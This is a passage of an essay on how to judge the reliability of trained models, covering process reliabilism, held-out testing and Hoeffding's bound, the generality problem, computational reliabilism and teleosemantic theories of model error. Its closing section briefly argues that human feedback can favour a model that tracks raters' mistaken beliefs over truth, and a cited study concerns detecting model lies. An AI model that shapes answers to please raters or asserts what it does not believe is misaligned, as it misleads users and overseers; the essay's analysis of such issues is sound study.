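# Judging the reliability of trained systems without an outside standard of correctness

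## What does it mean to ask whether a trained system forms beliefs reliably?

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have long asked how to tell a good way of forming beliefs from a bad one. The same question now applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which are trained by machine learning. People treat these models' answers as true or false, and nobody wrote down the procedure that produces them.

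Marking schoolwork is a simple case. A language model receives an arithmetic word problem with a worked solution and has to output whether the solution is correct. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) includes an item about Arnel, who has ten boxes with the same number of pencils in each. The solution multiplies 5 by 8 to get the 40 pencils he shared with friends, adds 10 to get 50, and divides by the ten boxes to get 5 pencils per box. The model then completes the sentence "I think this Claim is" with True or False. If it outputs True, how far should we trust that verdict and others like it?

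The model is a *trained system*, meaning that training on data or feedback, rather than rules written by a programmer, determined how it turns an input into an answer. Its *belief-forming process* is whatever procedure leads from the problem, the solution and the information stored in the model to the claim that the solution is correct. The model might in effect redo the sum, or it might respond to how tidy the solution looks, and a single verdict of True is compatible with either.

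The *reliability* of a process is the proportion of its claims that are true over a stated range of cases. If 900 of 1,000 verdicts on school problems are true, the process is 90% reliable for problems of that sort. The range is essential because reliability can differ from one range to another. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one model to score solutions written by another, then kept the highest-scoring solution. Results improved as the number of candidates rose to 400 and then declined. They attribute the decline to longer searches eventually finding wrong solutions that happen to score well. So a scoring model can do well on ordinary solutions and worse on solutions selected for their high scores.

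The scoring model outputs the probability that a solution is correct. It is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often solutions are correct, so that 70% of the solutions it scores at 70% are correct. Calibration is different from reliability. If half the solutions in a batch were correct, a model that gave every solution 50% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for marking them.

*Coherence* is the degree to which a system's answers are consistent with and support one another. If the model marks two solutions to the same problem as True, one ending in 5 pencils and the other in 6, at least one verdict is wrong, and an observer can tell this without knowing how many pencils a box holds. But a model that marked every solution False would never contradict itself in this way, and would be wrong about all the correct ones.

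An *answer key*, finally, is a set of answers that testers accept as correct (machine-learning papers call it ground truth or gold labels). For Arnel's problem the key contains the number 5. The problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school problems that Cobbe and colleagues had people write and solve. They estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors. Turning these answers into a key for *verdicts* requires deciding which solutions count as correct. Cobbe and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final number was right, so they accepted some solutions that reached it by bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues also wanted the intermediate steps checked, so they took part of the key for one trained system from another, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which compared each step with the human-written ones.

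### Process reliabilism

Process reliabilism is the best-known theory linking reliability to justification. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. He asked what wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation have in common, and answered that they often lead to error. Ordinary perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth.

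Goldman defined a process as a mapping from input states to beliefs. He meant a type of procedure rather than a single run of it, because only a type can be right 80% of the time. The definition fits a trained model fairly well, but any one verdict belongs to many types at once, such as marking arithmetic and marking problems about pencils, and the success rate depends on which type one picks. Good reasoning from a false premise can lead to a false conclusion, so for processes that start from other beliefs, Goldman required only that they yield truths when they start from truths, and that the starting beliefs themselves be justified. This applies to a marking model that works out its own answer and then compares it with the pupil's, because even a flawless comparison can produce a wrong verdict if the model's own answer is wrong.

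Reliability need not be perfect, and Goldman accepted that some justified beliefs are false. He left the required proportion of true beliefs vague because the everyday notion of justification is vague too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the proportion well above one half. The proportion of true beliefs a process actually produces also depends on its surroundings. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, notes that human vision would be unreliable in a world full of mirages, even if the eye and brain were unchanged.

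For trained systems, the most important feature of Goldman's account is that believers need not be able to show that their beliefs were formed reliably. His example is a person who once had excellent evidence for a conclusion and has forgotten the evidence but still remembers the conclusion. The belief is justified even if the person cannot defend it. On his account, young children and animals can also have justified beliefs without any views about where those beliefs come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three reasons against demanding more, for instance a second reliable belief that the process behind the first is reliable. People do not constantly monitor their beliefs in this way, so too few beliefs would count as justified. If a second level is necessary, it is hard to see why a third would not be. And a critic who thinks reliability is not enough at the first level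 has no obvious reason to accept it as enough at a higher one.

Many philosophers think the theory asks too little. In Laurence BonJour's 1980 counterexample, a man called Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against his having it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief is true and a reliable process produced it, yet to BonJour it looks no better than a hunch. Goldman had already considered a similar case, in which Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him falsely that his memories from the age of seven are fabrications. Jones goes on believing the memories, and Goldman agreed that he is not justified. He amended the theory so that a belief is also unjustified if the believer had another reliable procedure available that would have led him to give it up. For Jones, that procedure was taking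 proper account of what his parents told him. The amendment helps much less with Norman, who has no contrary evidence to take into account.

The theory also faces the opposite objection, that unreliable processes can produce justified beliefs. Suppose a demon feeds people experiences exactly like ours, all of them illusory. Their perception is unreliable, so the theory counts their beliefs as unjustified, although they have the same evidence as we do and use it equally well. One reply is to judge their processes by how often those processes succeed in the actual world, but it's not obvious why that is the right standard.

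Norman's case applies to machines more directly than the demon case does. Someone who uses a marking model without having seen any test results is in much the same position as a person with an untested gift. The marks may be 99% right without the user knowing it. Whether that is good enough depends on what one wants from justification, and it helps to separate some questions that discussions of reliability tend to treat as one.

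### Being correct, finding out, and relying

What makes an answer correct, how anyone finds out whether it is correct, and what entitles someone to rely on it are three separate questions.

Given the story about Arnel, 5 is the correct answer because of arithmetic, not because the answer key lists it. A misprint in the key would not change how many pencils a box holds. This distinction matters in practice because keys do contain mistakes. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found that label errors in popular test sets were common enough to hide real failures. After cleaning up items from fifteen of these sets, they found that the leading models of early 2025 still got some elementary word problems wrong.

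For other tasks, it is less clear whether there is a correct answer independent of human judgment. Wen and colleagues also had models output which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless, and used the majority vote of four people as the answer key for the test items. One can treat that vote as fallible evidence about helpfulness, just as the GSM8K key is fallible evidence about sums. Or one can hold that "helpful" here means only what people would approve of, in which case the task has a human standard built in and there is no further standard to check it against.

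A teacher can check a model's answers by redoing the sum, consulting the key or asking a better mathematician. She can also look for contradictions among the model's own verdicts, which requires no key. So a person can consistently hold that facts outside the model make its answers right or wrong, and that some, but not all, of its errors can be detected from its answers alone. A contradiction between 5 and 6 proves that there is a mistake but doesn't show where it is.

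A pupil who simply accepts the model's marks also has a belief-forming process, and if the marks are mostly right, then on Goldman's theory the pupil's beliefs are justified, even if nobody has consulted an answer key. Evidentialism, which Beddor describes as the main rival view, instead ties justification to the believer's evidence, and on most versions of it the pupil would need some reason to think the marks are good. Beddor concedes that reliabilism leaves something to luck, since two people may be alike in everything they can tell from the inside while only one of them is justified.

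The reliabilist answer seems tolerable for a single pupil, but much less so for a school choosing between two marking systems, because the school needs evidence of which one is more reliable. (Whether a system's own methods could supply that evidence without circular reasoning is a separate problem.) A good score against an answer key is such evidence, but it justifies relying on the system only for problems sufficiently like those in the test.

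### Outside of what?

People who argue about whether a trained system needs an "outside" standard often mean different things by "outside". A standard can be outside the single answer being judged, outside the model, or outside the training.

The model's verdicts on rival solutions to Arnel's problem are separate from the verdict in question and may conflict with it. But they come from the same model, so if it systematically misreads problems about sharing, all of its verdicts on Arnel's problem may be wrong.

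Another model's verdicts can serve as an outside check on a model. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies this check to Gemma 4B, a small model that marked solutions to mathematics problems without seeing the right answers. It reports how often Gemma's marks on 60 sampled questions agreed with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model that had the right answers. This is a sensible procedure, and Gemini's marks depend heavily on the human answer key. But Gemini is also a trained system. If its training left it with a bad habit, such as accepting fluent but faulty steps, its marks may contain the resulting errors, and if Gemma has the same habit, their agreement will hide it.

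The most demanding sense of an outside standard is one that lies outside the model's training. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a newer model's training text may include it. Although people wrote the answer key independently of the model, the model's agreement with it might partly be recall. Researchers can avoid this leakage, for example by writing a new problem after training has ended and solving it with a calculator, but no one can remove the ordinary influence of the training text, in which people do many sums and get most of them right. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) draws the relevant distinction for methods that improve a model by making its answers agree with each other. The step that does this is unsupervised because it uses no correct answers. The method as a whole, including everything that came before that step, is semi-supervised, which means that it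 combines unlabelled material with some that carries human guidance. A researcher who reports that a model improved with no outside help and a critic who replies that human judgement was already involved may therefore both be right.

### Does a model have beliefs?

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that a language model could have beliefs even if its goal is only to predict the next word. They think writers who deny this confuse a system's goal with its way of reaching that goal. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving offspring, and tracking the truth in some domains helped them do so. Similarly, a model might predict text better if it had an internal marker that separates true sentences from false ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model has one.

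They propose four conditions that such an internal state should meet to count as a belief, each a matter of degree. *Accuracy* requires that the state be mostly right on matters where the model ought to know the answer. *Coherence* requires that it be logically consistent and stay the same when someone rewords the sentence. For example, a model that represents "each box holds 5 pencils" as true should also represent "no box holds 6" as true. *Uniformity* requires that one method of reading the state work across subjects, for pencils as well as for capital cities. *Use* requires that the state influence what the model writes. An experimenter can test this by switching the state from true to false and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way.

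Accuracy alone is not enough to establish what a system believes, as an experiment by Herrmann and Levinstein shows. Other researchers had trained probes, which are small separate programs that read a model's internal activity and output whether the model takes a sentence to be true. On a set of common facts, these probes were right over 80% of the time. When the set also included denials such as "Paris is not the capital of France", their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences, so they were not tracking truth. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe would give answers about as coherent as one that tracked truth.

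A weaker question is whether treating a model as a believer helps to predict what it does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per setting, they gave the model 16 requests, some for a probability, some for a decision, and some for a bet at stated odds. From part of the responses they inferred a single number between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. This is good evidence that one underlying quantity drives the answers of strong models in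 these settings, though all three involve a yes-or-no unknown, and the quantity could be consistently mistaken.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal representations show little exact coherence when judged by formal theories of probability. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options that differed on four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted new ones 80% of the time, but the attribute that the language model named as decisive matched the one that the statistical model identified only 61% of the time. The statistical model only approximates how the language model chose, so some of the mismatch may come from its errors. Still, asking a marking model why it marked a solution True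 seems a poor way to learn what process produced the mark.

An assertion also doesn't always express a belief. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) observe in *Did you lie?* that a model that developers have trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may only have learned to give that response. Anyone trying to catch a model lying has to know which. The difference matters much less for marking sums, and a reader who doubts that machines have beliefs can take "belief" to mean a claim that the system presents as true. Either way, the verdict on Arnel's pencils is right or wrong, and some proportion of such verdicts are right.

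## How is reliability measured when the right answers are known?

When testers know the right answers, they can give a trained system the questions, compare its answers with the key and work out the percentage it got right. That percentage describes only the questions they asked, but a school that buys a marking model wants to know how it will do on homework that nobody has written yet. Researchers estimate this with a *held-out test*, in which they set some questions aside, build the model without them and score it on them at the end.

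### The held-out test

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, start from a simple case. A developer has examples that each pair an input with its correct label, such as an email labeled "spam" or a worked solution labeled "correct". She assumes that they are random draws from a single *distribution*, which determines which kinds of cases come up and how often. A model's accuracy is the probability that it correctly labels a new draw from that distribution. She can't observe the accuracy, because there are always more cases to come, but she can observe the model's success rate on her examples.

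If a finished model is tested on a random sample of labeled examples that were not used to build it, its success rate is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. The estimate from any one sample may be too high or too low by chance, but over many such samples the errors would average out to zero.

The estimate becomes biased if she used the same examples to choose the model. Imagine 100 models that each mark 1,000 true-or-false items by tossing a coin. Each has an accuracy of 50%, but the best score will typically be about 54%, because the highest scorer is the luckiest. Training is a much larger search of the same kind, since it adjusts a model until it fits the examples. Grote and colleagues call this double use of the data "double dipping". They note that a deep neural network, the type of program behind today's language models, will fit even pure noise very well and then fail on new cases.

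A developer splits her examples into two parts, trains on one, settles on a model, and only then scores it on the other. Each example she moves into the test part makes her estimate of the model's reliability more precise but leaves fewer examples for training.

How far might the score still be from the accuracy? The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound in 1963 that answers this. For n independent test questions and any margin ε,

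probability that score and accuracy differ by ε or more ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin, which gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). The natural logarithm of 40 is about 3.69. With 1,000 questions, 3.69 divided by 2,000 is 0.00184, and the square root of that is 0.043. If a model scores 90% on 1,000 fresh questions, its accuracy is therefore between 85.7% and 94.3%, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

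The bound holds regardless of the model's accuracy or internal workings, so it suits systems whose procedures nobody wrote down. This generality makes it conservative, and for a model that is right about 90% of the time, a more specialised calculation gives a narrower margin of roughly 1.9 points.

The 95% describes the procedure of drawing a test set and scoring a model on it. A particular test set is either representative or not, and the developer can't tell which from the score. In Goldman's terms, her belief about the model's accuracy comes from a process that is at least 95% reliable.

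She can use the test set only once. Suppose her first model scores 88%, and she changes it and keeps the new version because it scores 90%. She has now used the test set to choose the model, so the 90% is biased upward for the same reason as the best coin-tosser's 54%. If she had fixed a list of 100 models before testing any of them, she could correct for the extra tests by widening the margin from about 4.3 points to 6.4. That correction doesn't work if she designs each new model in response to the last score, because she is then in effect choosing among all the models she might have built.

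Mathematicians can sometimes do without a separate test set. *Statistical learning theory* bounds the gap between training score and accuracy on new data for the best-fitting model in a family, and the bound gets looser as the family gets richer. Straight lines are a limited family because moving one data point hardly shifts the line of best fit, whereas curves with many adjustable terms are a richer family and can bend to follow a single point. Developers of deep neural networks search families so rich that the theory gives no useful bound, so they rely heavily on held-out tests.

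### Where the guarantee breaks down

Hoeffding's bound relies on a correct answer key, test cases from the same distribution as the cases the model will be used on, and a test set that had no influence on the model. If 2% of the answer key's entries are wrong, a model that is always right scores 98%.

As with GSM8K, the test questions may already be in a model's training text. Grote and colleagues ask whether anyone can still test a model on unseen data when that text includes much of the internet. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 test questions appeared in the training text and the model recalls all the answers, while it can solve 70% of new questions. It will score about 76%, and the bound will put its accuracy between 71.7% and 80.3%, a range that excludes the true figure of 70% for new questions.

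A test can fail to match real use even when the developer has done everything right. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) describes a medical research case in which a model learns to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The X-rays of patients with Covid come from one public collection and those of patients without it come from another. The model picks up on differences between the collections that have nothing to do with the disease, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. A held-out test doesn't expose the shortcut because its images come from the same two collections, where the shortcut still works. The score is a sound estimate of accuracy on that mixture of images but a poor guide to how the model will do in a hospital.

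*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model is tested on and the cases it is later used on. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) cites a model that diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting. A model can also cause the shift. Once loan applicants learn what a lending model rewards, some of them change their behaviour, so the developers' sample no longer represents the applicants.

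Newer systems may well handle these particular cases better, but the limitation remains because the bound covers only draws from one distribution. Evidence about other conditions has to come from testing the system under them. Freiesleben and Grote call a model's performance *robust* to a change if it stays stable, within a stated tolerance, over a stated range of that change. A buyer therefore learns very little from hearing that a model is "robust" without hearing what it is robust to. For example, a marking model might be robust to bad handwriting but not to a new syllabus.

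### One answer, many success rates

Even with no shift, a model has more than one success rate. Suppose a model scores 95% on a test of 1,000 arithmetic questions. Fifty of them are long division, and it gets 30 of those right, or 60%. On the other 950 it gets 920 right, or about 97%. A pupil asks it for 1,554 ÷ 37. It outputs 42, which is correct, and the pupil believes it. Whether the process that produced this belief counts as reliable depends on whether we use the model's success rate on all arithmetic questions or only on long division.

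A system may answer 95% of arithmetic questions correctly but only 60% of long division questions, and both rates apply to its answer to a long division question. The same answer may also be a case of dividing a four-digit number by a two-digit one, of dividing with no remainder, and of answering a question on a Tuesday, each with its own success rate. Goldman's reliabilist theory has to specify which of these types determines the answer's reliability. Conee and Feldman (1998) argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that it can't.

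"The Generality Problem for Reliabilism" gives the example of a woman called Smith who looks out of a window and comes to believe there is a maple tree nearby. Her belief results from a visual process, a process of classifying trees by leaf shape, and a process of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). The last type is mostly unreliable, although it works for Smith because glass is transparent. The paper requires any solution to the problem of choosing the relevant type to follow a principle rather than select types case by case, to give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and to remain reliabilist. The last requirement excludes types such as "belief based on good evidence", because evidence rather than reliability would then determine whether a belief is justified.

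Everyday categories fail because there are too many of them and most are too broad. For example, a hasty glance is enough to tell that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has.

Engineers can in principle inspect a trained model's computations and find the procedure it used, but this would not settle which description of the procedure is the relevant one. Conee and Feldman make a similar point about psychology. When a pot of water boils at sea level, the event is a case of boiling water at sea level, of boiling water, and of boiling a liquid, and all of these descriptions are physically accurate. Inspection might show that the model calculated 42 rather than recalling it, which would rule out some descriptions, but the relevant process could still be dividing by 37, doing long division or doing arithmetic.

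Choosing the narrowest possible type doesn't solve the problem either. If the type includes only runs that match this one in every causally relevant detail, all of them end in the same belief. The belief that 1,554 ÷ 37 is 42 is necessarily true, so a process that leads only to that belief is perfectly reliable, even if the pupil used numerology. Conee and Feldman judge the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". The philosopher Michael Bishop replied that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification. Conee disputed this in *The specificity of the generality problem* (2013).

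A school deciding whether to rely on the model needs a good prediction of its accuracy. It can make one without finding the one type that settles justification, but the choice of category still matters. If half of the school's homework is long division, the model in the example will be right about 78% of the time on that homework, not 95%. The narrower category is more relevant but has less data. With only 50 long-division questions, Hoeffding's margin grows to 19 points, so a measured accuracy of 60% could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 41% to 79%.

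The philosopher James Beebe proposed a statistical rule that keeps dividing a type as long as the division changes the success rate. Dutant and Olsson (2013) argued in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* that the dividing goes on until each type includes only successes or only failures. For example, someone who multiplies positive whole numbers by adding them gets the right answer only for 2 × 2, so the rule produces a type that contains only 2 × 2 and counts as perfectly reliable.

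### Measuring over similar cases

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, keeps the type of process broad and restricts the cases used to measure its reliability. He considers a person who believes whatever an image-recognition system outputs and knows nothing else about it. She forms her beliefs the same way every time, so narrowing the type by what goes on in her head doesn't help. Almost any system fails when measured over every possible image. Most possible images are meaningless static, and in one 2019 study a vision model misclassified 97% of the possible poses of vehicles that it recognised perfectly in ordinary positions. Buijsman thinks people plainly can get justified beliefs from such systems, so he concludes that the range must be smaller.

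Buijsman measures reliability only over cases whose inputs are similar to the actual input and in which the system either gave a similar answer or should have given one. The system's success on these cases must also have an explanation other than luck, such as training on similar cases. One system that classified faces as male or female was right about 99% of the time for white men and as little as 65% of the time for other groups. On Buijsman's account, someone who relies on it can be justified for white men but not for the other groups, which seems right.

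The restriction to similar contents also works well for rare conditions. Suppose 2% of patients have a disease and a model outputs "healthy" for everyone. It is right about 98% of patients. But the cases that matter for a belief that someone has the disease are the patients whom the model labels ill or who are ill, and it is wrong about all of them.

It can be hard to decide which problems count as similar. The sums 1,554 + 37 and 1,554 ÷ 37 differ by a single character, so a model that processes text might treat them alike, but a teacher would call them different kinds of problem. Vandenburgh points out the reverse difficulty with X-rays, where shifting the patient by a few centimetres changes almost every pixel but not the medical situation. Buijsman requires that the range of problems not depend on where the system happens to succeed, and that it be large enough that 2 × 2 does not count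 as a range of its own. Many measures of similarity meet these requirements, and they can give different success rates, so much of the generality problem remains as a choice between measures.

His first requirement has a practical counterpart, which is that a tester has to define her categories before she sees the scores or else confirm them on fresh questions. If she notices in the results that the model did well on division by even numbers and reports that figure, she is double dipping, using the same data to choose the category and to measure performance on it.

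### Computational reliabilism

Often no representative test set exists, as with a model that proposes new drugs or one that a hospital adopts from another country. *Computational reliabilism*, which the philosopher Juan Durán and co-authors first developed for computer simulations, is an account of when people may rely on a system in such conditions without understanding how it works inside. In the version that Grote and colleagues discuss, it has four safeguards:

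- verification and validation, which includes formal checks and benchmark scores
- robustness analysis, which tests the system in varied settings
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of relevant experts

The current statement of computational reliabilism is Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026), which adapts Goldman's theory to computer systems and counts a system as reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. Durán sorts the evidence of reliability into three types of indicator: technical performance, the embedding of the system in scientific theory and expertise, and debate within the communities that use it. An earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, described the approach as frequentist, tying reliability to how often the outputs are right. *Beyond Transparency* instead ties it to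 the system's propensity to produce true outputs over an appropriate range of cases. This is an improvement, because a good record may come from easy cases. But a record doesn't directly show a propensity, so judgments of reliability now depend more on the indicators.

Durán's main example is a classifier that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It used about 1,850 identity photos, roughly 730 of which showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. Durán reads its score of 0.954 as about 95% accuracy, though strictly the score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random photo from the criminal group above a random one from the other group. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorised the photos. Durán argues that belief in its results is still unjustified,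 because its categories have no connection to what researchers know about crime.

The conclusion is surely right, but a tester can reach it more simply. Nearly 40% of the people in the photos belonged to the criminal group. Suppose instead that 1% of a population is criminal, and that the classifier is right about 95% of the people in each group. Out of 10,000 people, it will flag 95 of the 100 criminals and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only 16% of the people it flags will be criminals. This change in the proportion of criminals is a distribution shift, and it undermines the classifier's verdicts without any appeal to criminology. Durán's other indicators are more useful as a warning before anyone has representative data. If no known mechanism links faces to crime, the classifier is more likely to have found something peculiar to the photos.

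Durán leaves it unclear whether the indicators are evidence of reliability or part of what makes a system reliable. If reliability is a propensity to produce true outputs, a system could be reliable even if experts reject it. If expert acceptance is part of what makes a system reliable, reliability depends on more than truth. The first reading fits his definition better.

Grote and colleagues object that the theory may presuppose the standards it is supposed to provide. A history of successful use and the trust of experts are good evidence of reliability only in a field that already has sound standards for judging such systems. Machine learning often upsets those standards. Legal scholars, for example, disagree about how much weight judges should give to algorithmic estimates of risk. When experts don't know how far to trust a system, their trust is not good evidence that it is reliable.

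The objection doesn't apply equally to every field. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used a drug-search system called BenevolentAI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Other scientists warned that baricitinib could weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The researchers accepted limits on its use, and further laboratory tests supported their claim. The debate was informative because pharmacologists could find out what a drug does without relying on the system.

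IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched the local doctors' best judgement. Durán takes this to show that a system can be reliable in one place and not in another. That seems plausible, but disagreement alone doesn't show that the doctors were right, and patients' outcomes would be better evidence. The 2026 version of his theory gives community debate its own category, so this objection matters more to it than to the earlier version. Durán concedes that the theory has no rule for weighing conflicting indicators.

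### Robustness and knowledge

Vandenburgh thinks reliability is the wrong target even when testers can measure it perfectly. Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at exactly 8:14 has a true belief from a normally dependable source but doesn't know the time. Similarly, if a company runs 80% of the buses in a city and a bus causes a crash, the belief that the company is responsible has an 80% chance of being true, but a court shouldn't find against the company on that basis alone. Vandenburgh argues that some accurate models resemble these cases because they give the right answer for the wrong reason.

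To make this precise, he uses the *safety* condition from the theory of knowledge. A belief is safe if it is true in every nearby possible situation in which the person would still hold it. A model that tells gulls from warblers partly by whether there is water in the picture may be right nearly all the time, since gulls are usually near water. But if a warbler had landed on the gull's beach, the model would have labelled it a gull, so its correct answer about the actual gull was not safe. Researchers tested Covid detectors in a similar way, generating images that combined healthy lungs with the background features of Covid patients' X-rays, and the models did worse on them.

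Safety depends on where a model is used as well as on the model itself. A detector that confuses SARS with Covid can provide knowledge in a hospital that almost never sees SARS. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. Vandenburgh therefore asks for robustness only to the changes that users can expect. If determined attackers are rare where a model is used, a model that they could fool is no worse in this respect than human eyesight, which can be fooled by a mule painted to look like a zebra.

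Looking inside the model is a less direct check. Vandenburgh describes a program that receives two numbers, x and y, each 0 or 1, and has to output x. It computes x + 0.3xy and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5. The program is always right, but a tool that explains its decisions would show that the irrelevant input y had some influence. Grote and colleagues add that such tools can be wrong and can give conflicting explanations, so someone has to establish their reliability too.

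The weakest step in Vandenburgh's argument is the claim that one should trust a source only if it provides knowledge. Doctors routinely act on probable diagnoses, and a person can treat a 90% reliable answer as 90% likely to be true without claiming to know it. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* instead argues that reliability doesn't provide the moral justification needed for high-stakes decisions, and that people have to supply it through sound procedures around the model. Someone who rejects Vandenburgh's standard still has a reason to run his tests, because a model that relies on water in the background of an image will fail when the background changes.

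His condition also needs to be revised before it applies to arithmetic. Since 1,554 ÷ 37 is 42 in every possible situation, the pupil's belief counts as safe even if the model guessed. The natural revision is to ask whether the same method would have gone wrong on similar questions, such as 1,591 ÷ 37. That requires deciding which questions count as similar, which Buijsman's proposal also leaves open.

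## What makes a trained system's answer an error?

When a language model completes "Lightning never strikes the same place" with "twice", it accurately predicts how people finish that sentence, but the resulting claim is false, since lightning hits some tall buildings many times a year. A held-out test doesn't settle whether to judge the answer as a prediction or as a claim, because "twice" is correct if the answer key lists the words people actually wrote next, but not if it lists facts about the weather.

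The difficulty is clearest with a *pretrained model*, which developers have trained only to predict text and have not yet adjusted with human examples or feedback. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next in a text. It never checks anything against the weather. "Twice" is a success by the only standard that training applied, so anyone who calls it an error is using some other standard.

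One way to avoid the conflict is to change the definition of a fact. The computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala did this in a mathematical framework they introduced in 2024, which *Innovation* (2026) also uses. In this framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce, and a *hallucination* is any other statement. For a model trained on Wikipedia, every statement absent from Wikipedia is a hallucination, even if it is true, and every mistake in Wikipedia is a fact. This makes proofs easier because they don't require a definition of truth, but it can't explain what is wrong with the answer about lightning, which many documents contain.

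### Standards that come from learning

Philosophers faced a similar problem in explaining how an animal's brain state can be mistaken. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. But smoke from a stage machine is not an error about fire. It only weakens the correlation between smoke and fire. A theory of error therefore needs more than correlation. One family of theories, *teleosemantics*, adds the history that gave a state its function.

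In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske argued that learning can give an internal state a function, which makes error possible. A jay that eats a monarch butterfly and falls ill will leave monarchs alone afterwards. Before the illness, the sight of orange wings with black veins produced a state in the jay's brain that only correlated with monarchs. The illness connects that state to avoidance because the state indicated what made the jay ill. On Dretske's account, the state thereby acquires the function of indicating monarchs. If a harmless butterfly with similar wings later triggers the state, it is a misrepresentation because it fails to perform that function.

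Ruth Millikan's version relies on copying. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she held that a thing's function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why there are more things of that kind. A sperm cell's function is to fertilise an egg, although nearly all sperm cells fail. Likewise, a state could be wrong most of the time and still have the function of being right, if its occasional successes explain why it persists.

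Millikan applied the same idea to sentences. As *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains her view, linguistic devices are conventions that survive because of what they do for the people who use them. A declarative sentence's function is to give the hearer a certain belief, even if the hearer doesn't always form it. A sentence can have this function whatever is going on in the speaker's mind, which matters if the speaker is a language model.

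In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea said that a system has a task function when it reliably brings about a certain outcome in varied circumstances. It must do so because natural selection, learning from feedback or the system's own survival has stabilised the behaviour that produces the outcome. On his account, what an internal state represents depends on which of its relations to the world explain how the system performs this task. If a rat finds food by using a brain state that correlates with its position in a maze, that state represents position.

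These theories seem to fit machine learning well, because training uses feedback that preserves some internal states and changes others. If one of these theories is right, the training history determines what counts as an error, so no later interpreter has to supply a standard, although a training history can select for more than one thing.

### What does training select in a language model?

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a language model's internal states can represent things in the world even if the model has no camera or body. They say that to represent something, a state must carry information about it, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. Their biological example is neurons in the first visual area of the brain that fire when an edge is in view. Natural selection kept these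 neurons because they responded to edges, so a neuron that fires when there is no edge makes an error.

A language model can meet the information requirement indirectly. People write about dogs and elections because they have dealt with them, so the text carries information about both. Most people's knowledge of quarks is also indirect, since it comes through books and instruments. In a later summary for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, to meet the selection requirement. If fine-tuning rewards accurate answers, states that help produce true answers persist because they carry information about the world.

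They make a more tentative claim about pretraining. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the position on the board, because that is the best way to predict the next move. Experiments on such models have found internal states that encode the position and affect the output. In a game, tracking the board and predicting the text lead to the same answers. But a model that tracked the weather would predict the end of "lightning never strikes twice" worse than one that tracked what people say. On this account, the pretrained model's "twice" may not misrepresent anything, whereas the same answer from a model fine-tuned for accuracy is an error.

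*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* uses the same theory to reach a different conclusion. It argues that the states of a pretrained model represent only statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. For example, if people rate a model's answers to 1,000 questions and are mistaken about 20 of them, a model whose answers track the truth earns 980 rewards, while one whose answers track the raters' beliefs earns 1,000. Feedback of this kind therefore favours the second model, and it would favour the answer "twice" if the lightning question were among the 20.

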